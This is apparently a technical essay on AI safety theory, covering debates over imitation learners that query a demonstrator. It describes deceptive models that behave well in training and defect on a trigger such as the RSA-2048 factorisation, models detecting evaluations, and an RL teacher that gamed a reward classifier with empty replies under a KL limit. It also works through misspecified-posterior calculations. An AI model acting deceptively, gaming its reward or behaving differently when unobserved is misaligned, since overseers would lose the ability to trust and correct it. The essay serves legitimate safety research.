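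Christiano agreed that the queries would grow logarithmically "for a while", but said that this was the step that needed a theorem. Cohen admitted that it might be hard to formalise, except by restating his English argument in symbols as an assumption.

### Whether deceptive hypotheses would take turns

The example also requires the wrong hypotheses to err at different times. Cohen doubted that deceptive hypotheses would do this, because some moments offer far more influence over the world than others. Several hypotheses would therefore err at the same moment, and a single query would eliminate them all. Spreading out their errors would help them as a group by exhausting the people who answer queries, but no single hypothesis gains by erring at a less influential moment.

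Christiano replied that a crowded moment is a bad choice because a query is nearly certain. Suppose people are willing to answer a billion queries and there are two billion competent deceptive hypotheses. Some of the two billion best opportunities must then have at most a one-half chance of a query, and a competent hypothesis would find one of them.

Cohen answered that a query happens when a plausible hypothesis departs from the others, not on a schedule set in advance. While the truth is in the plausible set, a deceptive hypothesis therefore triggers a query by departing from it. The deceptive hypotheses could then succeed only if tired operators raised the plausibility threshold $\alpha$. Christiano had also assumed a fixed budget of queries, whereas Cohen cared about the share of steps that need one, which is one in a thousand for a billion queries in a trillion steps.

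Cohen's answer assumes that asking for help does no harm. In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021), Demski considers this assumption close to a "deal-breaker" for the approach. A deceptive hypothesis can control when the system asks for help by disagreeing with other hypotheses. A self-driving car, for example, might ask during an emergency manoeuvre. Christiano raised the related danger that many safe systems might all stop and wait at once.

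Keeping the system somewhere harmless until the queries end wouldn't solve this. A short program can wait as long as the longest-running program of about the same length that eventually halts. That maximum running time, known as the busy beaver function, grows faster than any computable function of program length.

### The ratio of deceptive to true weight

Kosoy's query bound grows with the ratio of the prior weight on deceptive models to the prior weight on the true model. Christiano gave a significant probability to this ratio being $2^{100}$ or more, which would allow about $10^{30}$ queries. If models are a trillion bits long, a 100-bit difference is one part in ten billion, and he would be surprised if the shortest honest and deceptive models were closer in length than that.

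Cohen pointed out that a single deceptive hypothesis with $n$ times the truth's weight needs only one query, not $n$. Christiano replied that if the shortest deceptive model is 100 bits shorter than the true one, there should be around $2^{100}$ deceptive models shorter than the truth, since one can add bits to the shortest. If the added bits do nothing, all the variants make the same predictions and one query eliminates them together, but if the bits determine when the false prediction occurs, each variant may need its own query.

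Cohen's main argument was that the ratio is probably small. A deceptive model has to compute the truth to mimic it, and also compute when to depart from it. The part that computes the truth should therefore be a simpler model on its own than the whole.

Christiano objected that a part can have a longer description than the whole, because a short program can write out a long program and then run it. A deceptive model might work out an accurate model of a person in this way. One could try to build an honest model by keeping the reasoning that finds the accurate model and removing the deceptive goal. Christiano thought the dispute depended entirely on whether this is possible. If it always were, designers could use the simplest model that fits the data without any further safeguard. The attempt might fail if the deceptive goal drives the search for the accurate model.

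Demski knows of no way to prove that deceptive hypotheses are longer than honest ones. A model that predicts people already has to describe goals and planning, so a deceptive hypothesis can reuse that description and add little length. A short piece of inserted code might turn any honest model into a deceptive one. Penalising slow programs doesn't clearly help either, because a deceptive program can spread its calculations over a long run.

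Kosoy proposed changing the prior instead. A hypothesis that describes a whole universe must also specify where in that universe the learner's data come from. Hypotheses about simulated learners may need fewer bits to specify this, because agents who want influence would choose to simulate learners at moments worth attacking. Her proposal uses a prior that favours short programs for the laws of the universe, and a separate prior for the rule that locates the data. The second prior favours rules that are easy to compute, even if they take many bits to describe. Every hypothesis can then use many bits to locate its data without a large penalty, so the deceptive ones lose their advantage.

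Christiano feared that an attacker could exploit any mistake in such a prior. Kosoy thought most mistakes would affect the true and the deceptive hypotheses in similar ways, so the ratio between them would stay much the same. Neither had a proof, and the ratio for any realistic prior remains a matter of opinion.

### A training method that returns one model

Hubinger thought most of the danger lay in the difference between gradient descent and Bayesian learning. He expected designers to prefer gradient descent even if they had enormous computing power, because it achieves more with the same computation. Gradient descent returns only the well-behaved network that is easiest to reach, so a true hypothesis elsewhere in the class does not help.

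He illustrated the risk with two networks that plan equally well and differ only in their goals. One has the goal that the designers intended. The other has a different goal, and behaves well during training because it expects this to serve that goal later. The difference in their description lengths is then roughly the difference between the goals:

$$K(M_{\text{aligned}}) - K(M_{\text{deceptive}}) \approx K(U_{\text{aligned}}) - K(U_{\text{deceptive}})$$

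Here $K$ is the length of the shortest description, $M$ is a network and $U$ is its goal. The intended goal has to include everything the designers care about, but the deceptive network can have a very simple goal, because almost any goal will motivate deception. If the intended goal takes 1,000 bits to describe and the simplest deceptive goal takes 50, a prior that halves with each additional bit gives the deceptive network $2^{950}$ times as much probability.

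Cohen doubted that a capable learner could rely on only one model. A person who hears an ambiguous sentence thinks of two meanings and asks which one the speaker intended, and a scientist designs experiments to separate rival theories. Hubinger agreed that an intelligent system compares hypotheses, but thought gradient descent could produce such a system without itself comparing them, much as evolution produced people. The system might then weigh many hypotheses in pursuit of its own goal, and nothing would make it ask for help when they conflicted.

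Even apart from correlated errors, comparing several trained networks could take a lot of compute. Christiano noted that running enough hypotheses could multiply the compute needed for each prediction by the ratio of deceptive to true weight. Demski estimated that a designer would need $10^{100}$ candidates to include an exact copy of his own brain, even under the deliberately low assumption of 100 neurons with ten possible settings each.

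### Telling training from deployment

In reply to Hubinger, Kosoy proposed a different way to train a predictor. A designer would generate a huge variety of artificial environments from a simplicity prior and reward the predictor for accurate predictions in them. The predictor would get no reward for asking for help and a negative reward for a bad misprediction. Before it had any contact with the real world, it would learn when to ask for help. Testing it in $n$ environments, each for as long as it will later be in use, could reduce the chance of failure to about $1/n$.

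Hubinger thought this might catch failures that occur at random, but not failures triggered by a specific signal. For example, a model could behave well until someone publishes the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Nobody knows how to factorise it, so designers cannot produce that signal in training. He expected any competitive system to have access to internet text, and to infer from it the year and whether it is still in training.

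Kosoy replied that under realizability the real environment is one more draw from the same prior, so a predictor cannot distinguish it from training. She argued that if Hubinger was sure a predictor could, he must think realizability is false and should count that as the main weakness of Cohen's result. Hubinger had understood realizability to mean only that the truth has positive weight in the prior, which wouldn't prevent a deceptive model from having more weight. Kosoy explained that Bayesian bounds get worse as the truth's weight shrinks, so getting a useful bound means treating the truth as if it were drawn from the prior. Hubinger agreed that, on that definition, the difficulty lay in the realizability assumption.

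Some arithmetic shows why both could be right. Let $f(\nu)$ be the predictor's chance of failure in environment $\nu$, and $F$ its average over the prior. If the real environment is $\mu$, then

$$F = \sum_\nu w(\nu) f(\nu) \geq w(\mu) f(\mu), \qquad \text{so} \qquad f(\mu) \leq \frac{F}{w(\mu)}$$

If the real environment has a weight of 0.001, an average failure rate of one in 100,000 means that the failure rate in the real environment is at most 1 per cent. If the weight is $2^{-100}$, the same limit requires an average below $10^{-32}$, which no amount of testing could confirm. A predictor could then recognise the real world and fail there while losing almost nothing in training, even though the truth is in the class. The ability to tell training from deployment is therefore evidence that the real world is not a typical draw from the training distribution, but it doesn't establish that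 the truth has zero weight.

Researchers now measure a closely related ability, which they call evaluation awareness. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 language models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by AUROC, the probability that it rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random one from real use, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scores ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest in each family scored highest. In 2025, Needham and colleagues had reported scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of AI agents at work.

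These results support Hubinger's expectation, with reservations. The models may be partly detecting writing style. Li and colleagues found that, among transcripts from real use, which model wrote the transcript explained 11 per cent of the variation in how test-like it seemed. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) reports that small models mostly match a prompt's format to familiar benchmarks, while the larger models it tested begin to rely on context. Test designers can remove clues in the format fairly easily, but faking the whole context of real use is much harder.

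A model that can spot a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic reported that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a more direct check, in which a simple classifier could separate test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of all six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, warns that detecting a test is separate from behaving differently because of it.

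All these models learned from human text, and people wrote the evaluations. Neither resembles Kosoy's artificial environments, so the measurements don't refute her proposal, but they suggest that good behaviour in today's tests is weak evidence of how a model will behave in deployment. A deceptive model also wouldn't need to classify every conversation correctly, because it could wait for one that was clearly real.

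### Optimising close to an imitator

So far the dispute has been about whether a learner would find the true hypothesis and keep it. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) showed that even an ideal Bayesian imitator whose hypothesis class contains the truth can fail to restrain a second system that maximises reward.

Developers of language models commonly do something similar. They first train a base model to predict human text, then adjust it to earn more reward, with a penalty on its KL divergence from the base model. The penalty is meant to keep the system close to human behaviour in case the reward is flawed. But the base model only approximates the people it learned from, so a small divergence from it doesn't guarantee behaviour close to theirs.

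Suppose a clerk never approves payments to herself, but the imitator gives such an approval a probability of 1 per cent. Using the imitator to predict the clerk adds only 0.01 nats of loss. An optimiser that approves these payments at the same 1 per cent rate has zero divergence from the imitator, but infinite divergence from the clerk, because she never approves them.

The theorem concerns the first occurrence of some event that is simple to describe, such as the start of the year 2030. For every hypothesis about the demonstrator, the class contains a variant that makes the same predictions until the event and afterwards predicts actions that are almost optimal for the reward. Let $\Delta$ be the number of extra bits needed to describe the event, the reward and the search for a good plan. Each variant has at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of its original, and this ratio stays the same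 until the event, as it does for a deceptive hypothesis.

When the event occurs, the mixture therefore assigns probability at least $2^{-\Delta}$ to the demonstrator pursuing reward from then on. An optimiser can adopt that behaviour permanently while diverging from the mixture by at most $\Delta$ bits in total. If $\Delta$ is 200, this divergence is 139 nats, however long the system runs. A limit of 0.01 nats per token would allow it after about 14,000 tokens. More training data barely helps, because the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows extremely slowly.

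Cohen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in Mixtral, an openly available language model. They trained it to play a teacher in a written conversation, while a copy without this training played the student. The teacher earned more reward when an automatic classifier rated the student's replies as more positive. They limited the teacher's total divergence from the base model to 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation.

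With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to give empty replies. The student then did the same, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. The first few empty replies used much of the teacher's budget, but later ones used little because the base model assigns high probability to a pattern continuing. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more empty replies. With 10 nats, it behaved similarly but less consistently. When GPT-3.5 Turbo compared transcripts, it chose the untrained teacher over the 20-nat one 89 per cent of the time.

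A budget of 10 nats allows behaviour that is about 22,000 times less likely under the base model. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence, so the trained teacher was probably further from real people than from the base model. The experiment supports the idea that an optimiser can switch an imitator to a simple pattern with only a small, one-time divergence from the base model. But Mixtral is not an exact Bayesian learner, and the experiment didn't test whether pursuing reward is itself a simple pattern, which the theorem also requires.

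One proposed remedy is to replace the mixture with an imitator that asks for help. As long as the true model of the demonstrator remains plausible, this imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does, so an optimiser that stays close to the imitator is at least as close to the demonstrator. This remedy still requires realizability, and in 2024 nobody knew how to approximate such an imitator in practice. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) instead makes the reward deliberately pessimistic. In its tests, a system trained on this reward did better without a KL penalty than with one.

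### Which objections are about realizability

Christiano's two objections are partly about realizability in a quantitative sense, meaning how much weight the prior gives the truth. The theorems require only a positive weight, and $2^{-10^{14}}$ is positive, but a truth with so little weight is nearly missing from the prior. The prior's weights sum to at most 1, so the ratio of the deceptive hypotheses' weight to the truth's is always below $1/w(\text{truth})$. If the truth had a weight of 0.001, the ratio would be at most 999 and his example would need fewer than a thousand queries. But a tiny weight doesn't by itself make the ratio large. If Cohen is right that deception takes extra bits, the truth could have almost no weight and still outweigh its deceptive rivals. As Kosoy argued, Hubinger's point about telling training from deployment is also an objection to realizability in this stronger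 sense.

His objection to gradient descent applies even when the prior includes the truth. Suppose the truth has a weight of 0.3 and a deceptive hypothesis has 0.4. An imitator that keeps both asks for help when they disagree, while a training method that returns only the most probable model returns the deceptive one. The theorem about optimisers would also hold even if the truth had half the prior weight. Demski's worry about badly timed queries applies whatever the weight of the truth, because a deceptive hypothesis can force a query whenever it is plausible.

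## What happens to querying when the truth is missing

An example with two hypotheses shows exactly what Cohen and colleagues' imitator does when the demonstrator's policy is missing from its class.

### A coin that neither hypothesis describes

A demonstrator chooses heads or tails at every step, each with probability 1/2. The hypothesis class contains only two policies, with equal prior weights. The heads-heavy one gives heads a probability of 3/4, and the tails-heavy one gives it 1/4. The plausibility threshold α is 0.01. I calculated the numbers below from the imitator's rules; they are not experimental results.

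While both hypotheses are plausible, the lowest probability that either assigns to heads is 1/4, and the same is true of tails. The imitator therefore chooses heads and tails with probability 1/4 each, and queries the demonstrator with probability 1/2. Heads comes up with probability 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/2, which matches the demonstrator's rate.

As in the earlier example with these two hypotheses, the odds depend only on the difference between the numbers of heads and tails, and they change by a factor of three each time that difference changes by one. At a difference of four, the odds are 81 to 1, and the less likely hypothesis is still plausible with 1.2 per cent of the weight. At a difference of five, the odds are 243 to 1, and it drops out with 0.4 per cent. Each query moves the difference up or down by one with equal probability, and such a random walk takes $k^2$ moves on average to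 get $k$ away from its start. One hypothesis therefore drops out after an average of 25 queries, or about 50 steps. The number varies a lot between runs, and one run in 16 ends after five queries.

With only one hypothesis left, the imitator never queries the demonstrator again, so the weights never change. From then on, it chooses heads three-quarters of the time in half of all runs, and tails three-quarters of the time in the other half. Suppose that ten tails in a row would do some damage. Over a given ten steps, the demonstrator produces them with probability 0.1 per cent, while an imitator that has settled on the tails-heavy hypothesis produces them with probability 5.6 per cent.

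A learner that sees every toss keeps swinging between the two hypotheses, as in a similar example by Bengio and colleagues. The imitator stops querying at the first large swing and stays with whichever hypothesis was ahead then.

The two hypotheses here are crude, with a gap of 0.144 nats per step. Better ones reduce the error but don't prevent the lock-in. With hypotheses that give heads probabilities of 0.478 and 0.522, the gap is 0.001 nats. The imitator then asks at about 4.5 per cent of steps, and one hypothesis drops out after about 2,700 queries spread over 60,000 steps. After that, ten tails in a row have a probability of at most 0.15 per cent, hardly worse than the demonstrator's. But the error compounds, and a run of 100 tails can be about 80 times as likely as it should be.

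### Wrong agreement and endless disagreement

In the coin example, the hypotheses that remain plausible agree with each other and are wrong, but hypotheses can also share an error from the start. If every hypothesis has the clerk approving 90 per cent of travel claims and she actually approves 60 per cent, the imitator never asks her about travel claims and never discovers the error. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that similar language models share most of their remaining error, which suggests that this could be common.

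The opposite failure is that the plausible hypotheses keep disagreeing and the querying never tapers off. Suppose the clerk approves exactly four of every eight requests that reach her, in any order she likes. The two hypotheses are the same as before, with approval in place of heads. The difference between approvals and rejections never exceeds four, so with α at 0.01 both hypotheses stay plausible and the imitator refers half of all requests to her for ever. The theorem's limit on total querying does not hold here.

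Endless querying wastes the clerk's time, but it is safer than agreement on a wrong policy, at least if asking does no harm, because the imitator keeps a cautious estimate of every action and the clerk keeps making half the decisions. If the imitator's remaining hypotheses agree on a wrong policy, it stops asking, and from the outside it looks the same as an imitator that stopped because it had learned the clerk's policy.

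### No threshold is low enough

Cohen and colleagues advise setting α well below the truth's prior weight, which is impossible if that weight is zero. In the coin example, even a very small α only delays the failure, so the problem is not just a defect of the proof.

| α | Difference at which a hypothesis drops out | Average queries before that |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 5 | 25 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 13 | 169 |
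| $10^{-14}$ | 30 | 900 |
| $10^{-100}$ | 210 | 44,100 |

A random walk eventually passes any fixed limit, so for every positive α the imitator locks in with probability 1 and ends up just as wrong as before. The average number of queries grows with the square of the number of zeros in α. A designer who knows how long the system will run can choose an α small enough that lock-in probably won't happen in that time. For a million steps and a 95 per cent chance of no lock-in, α has to be around $10^{-756}$, and the imitator then queries the demonstrator about half a million times. The system is safe in this case mostly because the demonstrator is still making so many of the decisions.

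Adding the true hypothesis, 1/2, changes the trade-off. With three equally weighted hypotheses and α at 0.01, the chance that the truth ever drops out is at most 3 per cent. Lowering α to $10^{-6}$ reduces this bound to 0.0003 per cent. Each false hypothesis loses an average of 0.144 nats per query relative to the truth, so the lower α requires only about 64 more queries.

### What statisticians know about misspecified posteriors

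The coin is unusual because its two hypotheses are exactly equally far from the truth. Berk's *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (1966) showed that, under certain conditions, the posterior ends up within a set that may contain several parameter values, though it contains only the true value when the model is correct. The paper also gave an example in which the posterior never settles on any distribution over that set. Berk's *Consistency a Posteriori* (1970) gave conditions under which the posterior settles on a single value even if the model is wrong.

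Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, showed that when the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the posterior concentrates near the hypothesis with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, under conditions on the prior and on the complexity of the class. They also covered classes with several closest hypotheses. Their example is a set of bell curves centred at −1 or below, or at 1 or above, for data whose true centre is 0. They called this situation somewhat artificial and knew of no more interesting example. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, gave examples with infinite classes in which the posterior fails to concentrate near the closest hypothesis even though the prior puts positive weight there.

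Even a near-tie can mislead the imitator, because it stops collecting data as soon as its plausible hypotheses agree, whereas these theorems describe what happens as data accumulate forever. Changing the heads-heavy hypothesis from 0.75 to 0.74 makes it strictly the closer of the two to the truth. A learner that updated on every toss would converge on it. The imitator, with α still at 0.01, settles on the other hypothesis in nearly half of all runs. Getting this below 5 per cent requires an α of about $10^{-57}$ and some 9,000 queries.

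This is a counterexample to Cohen and colleagues' unproved suggestion that the imitator will plausibly avoid bad events if the best approximation in the class avoids them. The best approximation here assigns ten tails in a row a probability of about one in 700,000. In nearly half of all runs, the imitator discards that approximation and assigns the same sequence a probability of 5.6 per cent.

### What the minimum still guarantees

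One part of the safety argument never mentions the truth. The imitator's own probability for an action is the lowest that any plausible hypothesis gives it, so for every hypothesis $\hat\pi$ in the plausible set,

$$p(a \mid h) \leq \hat\pi(a \mid h)$$

Cohen and colleagues use this only for the demonstrator's true policy, but it holds for every member of the set by the definition of a minimum. A single hypothesis that avoids the bad action and stays plausible is therefore enough for safety, even if it gets many harmless choices slightly wrong.

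Adding the bound over all steps extends it to a whole run. Suppose $\hat\pi$ never gives dangerous actions a total probability above $\varepsilon$. Then the chance that the imitator takes one on its own within $T$ steps, with $\hat\pi$ plausible throughout, is at most $T\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a billion and the run lasts a million steps, the bound is 0.1 per cent. It excludes dangerous actions that the demonstrator might take when the imitator asks her. It also covers only danger that lies in a single action. If the danger lies in a sequence of individually harmless steps, such as ten tails in a row, the probabilities have to be multiplied along the sequence, as they are in the original theorem.

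The minimum offers no protection against an action that no hypothesis in the class rules out. If every hypothesis gives the clerk at least a 1 per cent chance of approving a payment to herself, the imitator will approve at least 1 per cent of such payments without asking, whatever α is.

A protective hypothesis also has to predict the demonstrator's answers well enough to survive. Lowering α does help it last longer. If it does worse than the leading hypothesis by 0.001 nats per query, it lasts for about 4,600 queries when α is 0.01 and about 32,000 when α is $10^{-14}$. If the queries stop, the hypothesis only has to last until then, because its weight no longer changes afterwards.

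A designer can also add protective hypotheses to the class, such as a copy of an existing hypothesis that gives one kind of action probability zero and scales up the probabilities of the rest. If the copy takes 20 more bits to describe, it starts with about a millionth of the original's weight. As long as the demonstrator never takes the forbidden action, each of her answers is at least as likely under the copy as under the original, so the copy's weight never falls relative to the original's. Once the original has half the posterior weight, the copy has at least about one two-millionth, so an α below that keeps the copy plausible, and the imitator doesn't take the action without asking.

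Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent relies on a similar device, but their proof uses a copy of the true model of the environment. For the imitator, a copy of any leading hypothesis is enough, whether or not that hypothesis is true. The extra querying is modest, since the copy makes the imitator ask only when it would otherwise have taken an action of that kind, and the copy disappears once the demonstrator takes such an action herself. The device protects only against actions that a short program can recognise, such as "approve a payment to yourself", so it may not cover "approve a payment that will turn out to be fraudulent".

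### When the closest hypothesis stays plausible

For hypotheses that nobody constructed to be safe, the question is whether the one closest to the truth, call it $\pi^*$, stays in the plausible set. Let $W$ now be the inverse of the posterior weight of $\pi^*$ instead of the truth's, and let $\xi$ be the Bayesian mixture. After a query,

$$\mathbf{E}[W_{\text{next}}] = W \sum_a \pi^d(a)\,\frac{\xi(a)}{\pi^*(a)}$$

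The true policy $\pi^d$ and $\pi^*$ no longer cancel, but $\xi$ is an average of the hypotheses, so $W$ still can't rise on average if every hypothesis $\pi$ in the class satisfies

$$\sum_a \pi^d(a)\,\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi^*(a)} \leq 1$$

Kleijn and van der Vaart prove this inequality for convex classes, which contain every weighted average of their members. Their proof mixes a small share $\lambda$ of $\pi$ into $\pi^*$. The result is still in the class, so it can't be closer to the truth than $\pi^*$. The change in divergence is therefore not negative:

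$$-\sum_a \pi^d(a)\,\ln\!\left(1 + \lambda\Big(\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi^*(a)} - 1\Big)\right) \geq 0$$

For a very small $\lambda$ the left side is close to $\lambda$ times $1 - \sum_a \pi^d(a)\pi(a)/\pi^*(a)$, so that difference can't be negative either.

Neither Kleijn and van der Vaart nor Cohen and colleagues combine this inequality with the plausible set, but the rest of the argument still holds when they are combined. $W$ is a supermartingale that starts at $1/w(\pi^*)$, so by Ville's inequality the closest hypothesis stays plausible forever with probability at least $1 - \alpha/w(\pi^*)$. This assumes that the demonstrator's answers are independent draws from one distribution. A convex class with more than one member has uncountably many, while the imitator needs a countable list. But the proof only compares $\pi^*$ with weighted averages, so it works for any list whose closest member is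 at least as close to the truth as every weighted average of the members.

For a coin, this means all the hypotheses must err on the same side of the true probability, unless one of them is exactly right. If the true probability of heads is 1/2 and the hypotheses give it 1/4 and 0.4, every average of the two is further from 1/2 than 0.4 is. The sum in the condition is 0.94, and with equal priors and α at 0.01, the better hypothesis stays plausible with probability at least 98 per cent. The imitator will probably settle on this hypothesis, which is the least false policy available but still produces ten tails in a row six times as often as the demonstrator does.

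With 1/4 and 3/4, the equal average is exactly the truth, and the sum is 5/3. Large models are probably like this second case. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that pooling the predictions of similar language models lowers the loss, which suggests that an average is often closer to the truth than its members.

A designer could respond by adding averages of the hypotheses to the list. In the coin example, adding just the equal average makes the class realizable. More generally, a fine grid of averages still allows ties, but mostly between neighbours that predict nearly the same thing, so locking in to either does little harm. Adding averages does not correct errors that all the hypotheses share, and the number of possible averages grows very quickly with the number of hypotheses.

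### Tempered posteriors

Another response is to make the learner update more slowly. A tempered posterior raises each likelihood to a power $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 before multiplying it into the hypothesis's weight. With $\gamma$ at 1/2, four answers count for as much as two normally would. The statistician Peter Grünwald has long argued for tempered posteriors when the model may be wrong.

Their use here follows from repeating the last calculation with the exponent in place. The inverse of the tempered weight of $\pi^*$ never rises on average if, for every hypothesis $\pi$,

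$$\sum_a \pi^d(a)\left(\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi^*(a)}\right)^{\gamma} \leq 1$$

This can hold for a small $\gamma$ when it fails for $\gamma = 1$. Kleijn and van der Vaart observe that as $\gamma$ approaches zero, the amount by which this sum falls short of 1 becomes proportional to how much further $\pi$ is from the truth than $\pi^*$. So if $\pi^*$ is strictly the closest member of a finite class, a single $\gamma$ works for all its rivals, and the bound $\alpha/w(\pi^*)$ on the chance of losing $\pi^*$ applies again without requiring convexity.

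Suppose an imitator has two hypotheses about a fair coin, which put the probability of heads at 1/4 and 0.6. These lie on opposite sides of the truth, so the convexity argument fails. With α at 0.01, an ordinary imitator drops the better hypothesis, 0.6, in about one run in ten. An exponent of 0.44 satisfies the condition and limits that chance to 2 per cent, but it raises the average number of queries from about 30 to about 85.

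With two equally weighted hypotheses, tempering has the same effect as lowering α, here to about 0.00003, so the exponent also measures how much a lower α achieves without tempering. The table gives upper limits on the chance that the closest hypothesis ever drops out, for a fair coin, equal priors and an ordinary posterior. In the last row, where two hypotheses tie, it gives the exact chance that each drops out.

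| Probabilities of heads in the class | α = 0.01 | α = $10^{-4}$ | α = $10^{-6}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 (truth included) | 3% | 0.03% | 0.0003% |
| 1/4, 0.4 (same side) | 2% | 0.02% | 0.0002% |
| 1/4, 0.6 (opposite sides, one closer) | 13% | 1.7% | 0.2% |
| 1/4, 3/4 (exact tie) | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The limit falls in proportion to α in the first two rows, but only as $\alpha^{0.44}$ in the third. No exponent helps in the last row, because the sum is $(3^{\gamma} + 3^{-\gamma})/2$, which is above 1 for every positive $\gamma$. For the near-tie between 1/4 and 0.74, the exponent has to be about 0.02, so each answer gets a fiftieth of its normal weight.

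The right exponent depends on the truth, which the designer doesn't know. Grünwald has proposed estimating it from the data, but an imitator that has stopped querying has no new data to estimate it from. An infinite class may have no single exponent that works. Suppose a coin is fair, the closest hypothesis gives heads probability 3/4, and its rivals give 0.24, 0.249, 0.2499 and so on. Each rival is closer to the truth than the one before, with the gap between it and the closest hypothesis shrinking toward zero, and so needs a smaller exponent. Ramamoorthi and colleagues show that one exponent works for a whole convex set of rivals if all of them are further from the truth than $\pi^*$ by at least some fixed amount, but their proof doesn't cover other sets.

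### Different situations, different closest hypotheses

The argument so far assumes that the demonstrator faces the same choice at every step. Ramamoorthi and colleagues extend their results to observations that are independent but not identically distributed, in work they describe as preliminary. For an imitator in a changing environment, the Ville argument still works if the condition holds at every history where the imitator queries the demonstrator. This is a strong requirement, because the same hypothesis must be the closest one in every such situation.

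Suppose half the requests that reach the clerk are for loans and half are for grants, and she approves each kind with probability 1/2. Hypothesis A is right about loans but gives grants a 3/4 chance of approval, while hypothesis B is right about grants and makes the same mistake about loans. Her answers about loans favour A on average and her answers about grants favour B, so the overall odds follow a random walk. With equal priors and α at 0.01, one of the two drops out after about 75 queries. If A remains, the imitator approves three-quarters of all grants from then on and never asks the clerk about them, even though B, which it discarded, was exactly right about grants.

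Here the designer can repair the class by letting the imitator combine hypotheses, using one for loans and another for grants. One of the four possible combinations is the clerk's true policy. With 100 kinds of request and two candidate rules for each, there are $2^{100}$ combinations. If they start with equal weights, α has to be well below $2^{-100}$.

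## What happens to the harm and deception bounds when the truth is missing

A guardrail needs an estimate of harm at least as high as the real risk, and a theory that is wrong about many other things could still supply one. The guarantees against deceptive hypotheses depend more on the true hypothesis being among those considered, because an honest approximation of it can lose its posterior weight to a deceptive one.

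### The closest theory in place of the true one

Bengio and colleagues remark that if the observations are independent draws from one distribution, the posterior can settle even when the true theory is not in the class. The theories with the smallest KL divergence from the truth take its place, and their combined weight tends to 1. They don't restate the harm bound for this case, but the original argument still works. Let $\hat\tau$ be the closest theory, and suppose no other theory is equally close. As before, $\tilde\tau$ is the theory with the largest product of posterior weight and harm probability. Once $\hat\tau$ has the largest weight,

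$$w(\hat\tau)\,h(\tilde\tau) \geq w(\tilde\tau)\,h(\tilde\tau) \geq w(\hat\tau)\,h(\hat\tau)$$

and so $h(\hat\tau) \leq h(\tilde\tau)$. The guardrail's estimate is at least as high as the closest theory's estimate, but the true probability of harm no longer appears in the inequality.

Suppose that in one context in a million an action has a 50 per cent chance of causing harm, while the closest theory puts the chance at 0.01 per cent. The theory is right everywhere else. In the dangerous context its divergence from the truth is

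$$0.5\,\ln\frac{0.5}{0.0001} + 0.5\,\ln\frac{0.5}{0.9999} \approx 3.9 \text{ nats}$$

Averaged over all contexts, the gap per step is about 0.000004 nats, a twenty-thousandth of the estimated gap per token for the best language model that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured. Yet in this context the theory understates the probability of harm 5,000-fold, so a guardrail with a threshold of 1 per cent approves the action. If contexts arrive at random, this causes one accident in two million steps on average. If the system that proposes actions has learned to look for this context, it could cause harm on every second attempt.

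Under misspecification, the inequality above still gives a bound on harm, though a weaker one. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a commentary on the harm bound, therefore goes too far in claiming that misspecification leaves "no graceful degradation" and voids the guarantee entirely. The claim is close to right for rare and severe harms, though, because the remaining bound can be thousands of times too low.

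### Why the closest theory may be wrong about harm

KL divergence counts an error about harm in proportion to how often the dangerous context occurs. A theory that is right about harm can therefore end up with less posterior weight than one that is wrong about it. Suppose theory A is the one above, with a total gap of 0.0010 nats per observation, including its error about harm. Theory B is right about harm but slightly worse at predicting the weather, with a gap of 0.0011. If they start with equal weights, B has less than a millionth of the weight after about 138,000 observations. In about seven runs out of eight, the dangerous context hasn't occurred by then.

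One recorded accident multiplies the odds in B's favour by 5,000, enough to offset about 85,000 ordinary observations. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, explains that log loss grows without limit as the predicted probability goes to zero, so the choice of closest model depends heavily on rare observations. Statisticians usually regard this as a weakness, and Jewson reviews alternative losses that limit the influence of outliers. A guardrail that used one of these might treat the accident as an outlier and learn little from it.

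Other methods in his review suit a guardrail better, such as using models with heavier tails, which give extreme events more probability. In Bengio and colleagues' simulation of an exploding gambling machine, every theory assumed that payoffs followed a normal distribution. The chance of a value at least five units above the centre is about one in 3.5 million under a standard normal distribution, but about one in 490 under Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom.

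A designer can also replace log loss with a loss that weights errors about harm more heavily. In the example, a weight of 27 makes B the closest theory instead of A. But the extra weight has no effect until the dangerous context appears in the data. Jewson also warns that changing the loss changes how confident the posterior is, so the designer has to calibrate the loss's scale separately.

Even a theory with the right average can leave a guardrail overconfident. Suppose accidents come in groups of four because one fault damages four machines, while every theory treats them as separate events with a fixed rate. The closest theory has the correct rate, but the posterior around it is only half as wide as it should be. The upper end of a 95 per cent interval then lies below the true rate in about 16 per cent of runs, instead of 2.5 per cent. More data narrows the interval but doesn't reduce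 this error rate. More generally, Jewson points out that more data reduces the influence of the prior but usually can't fix misspecification.

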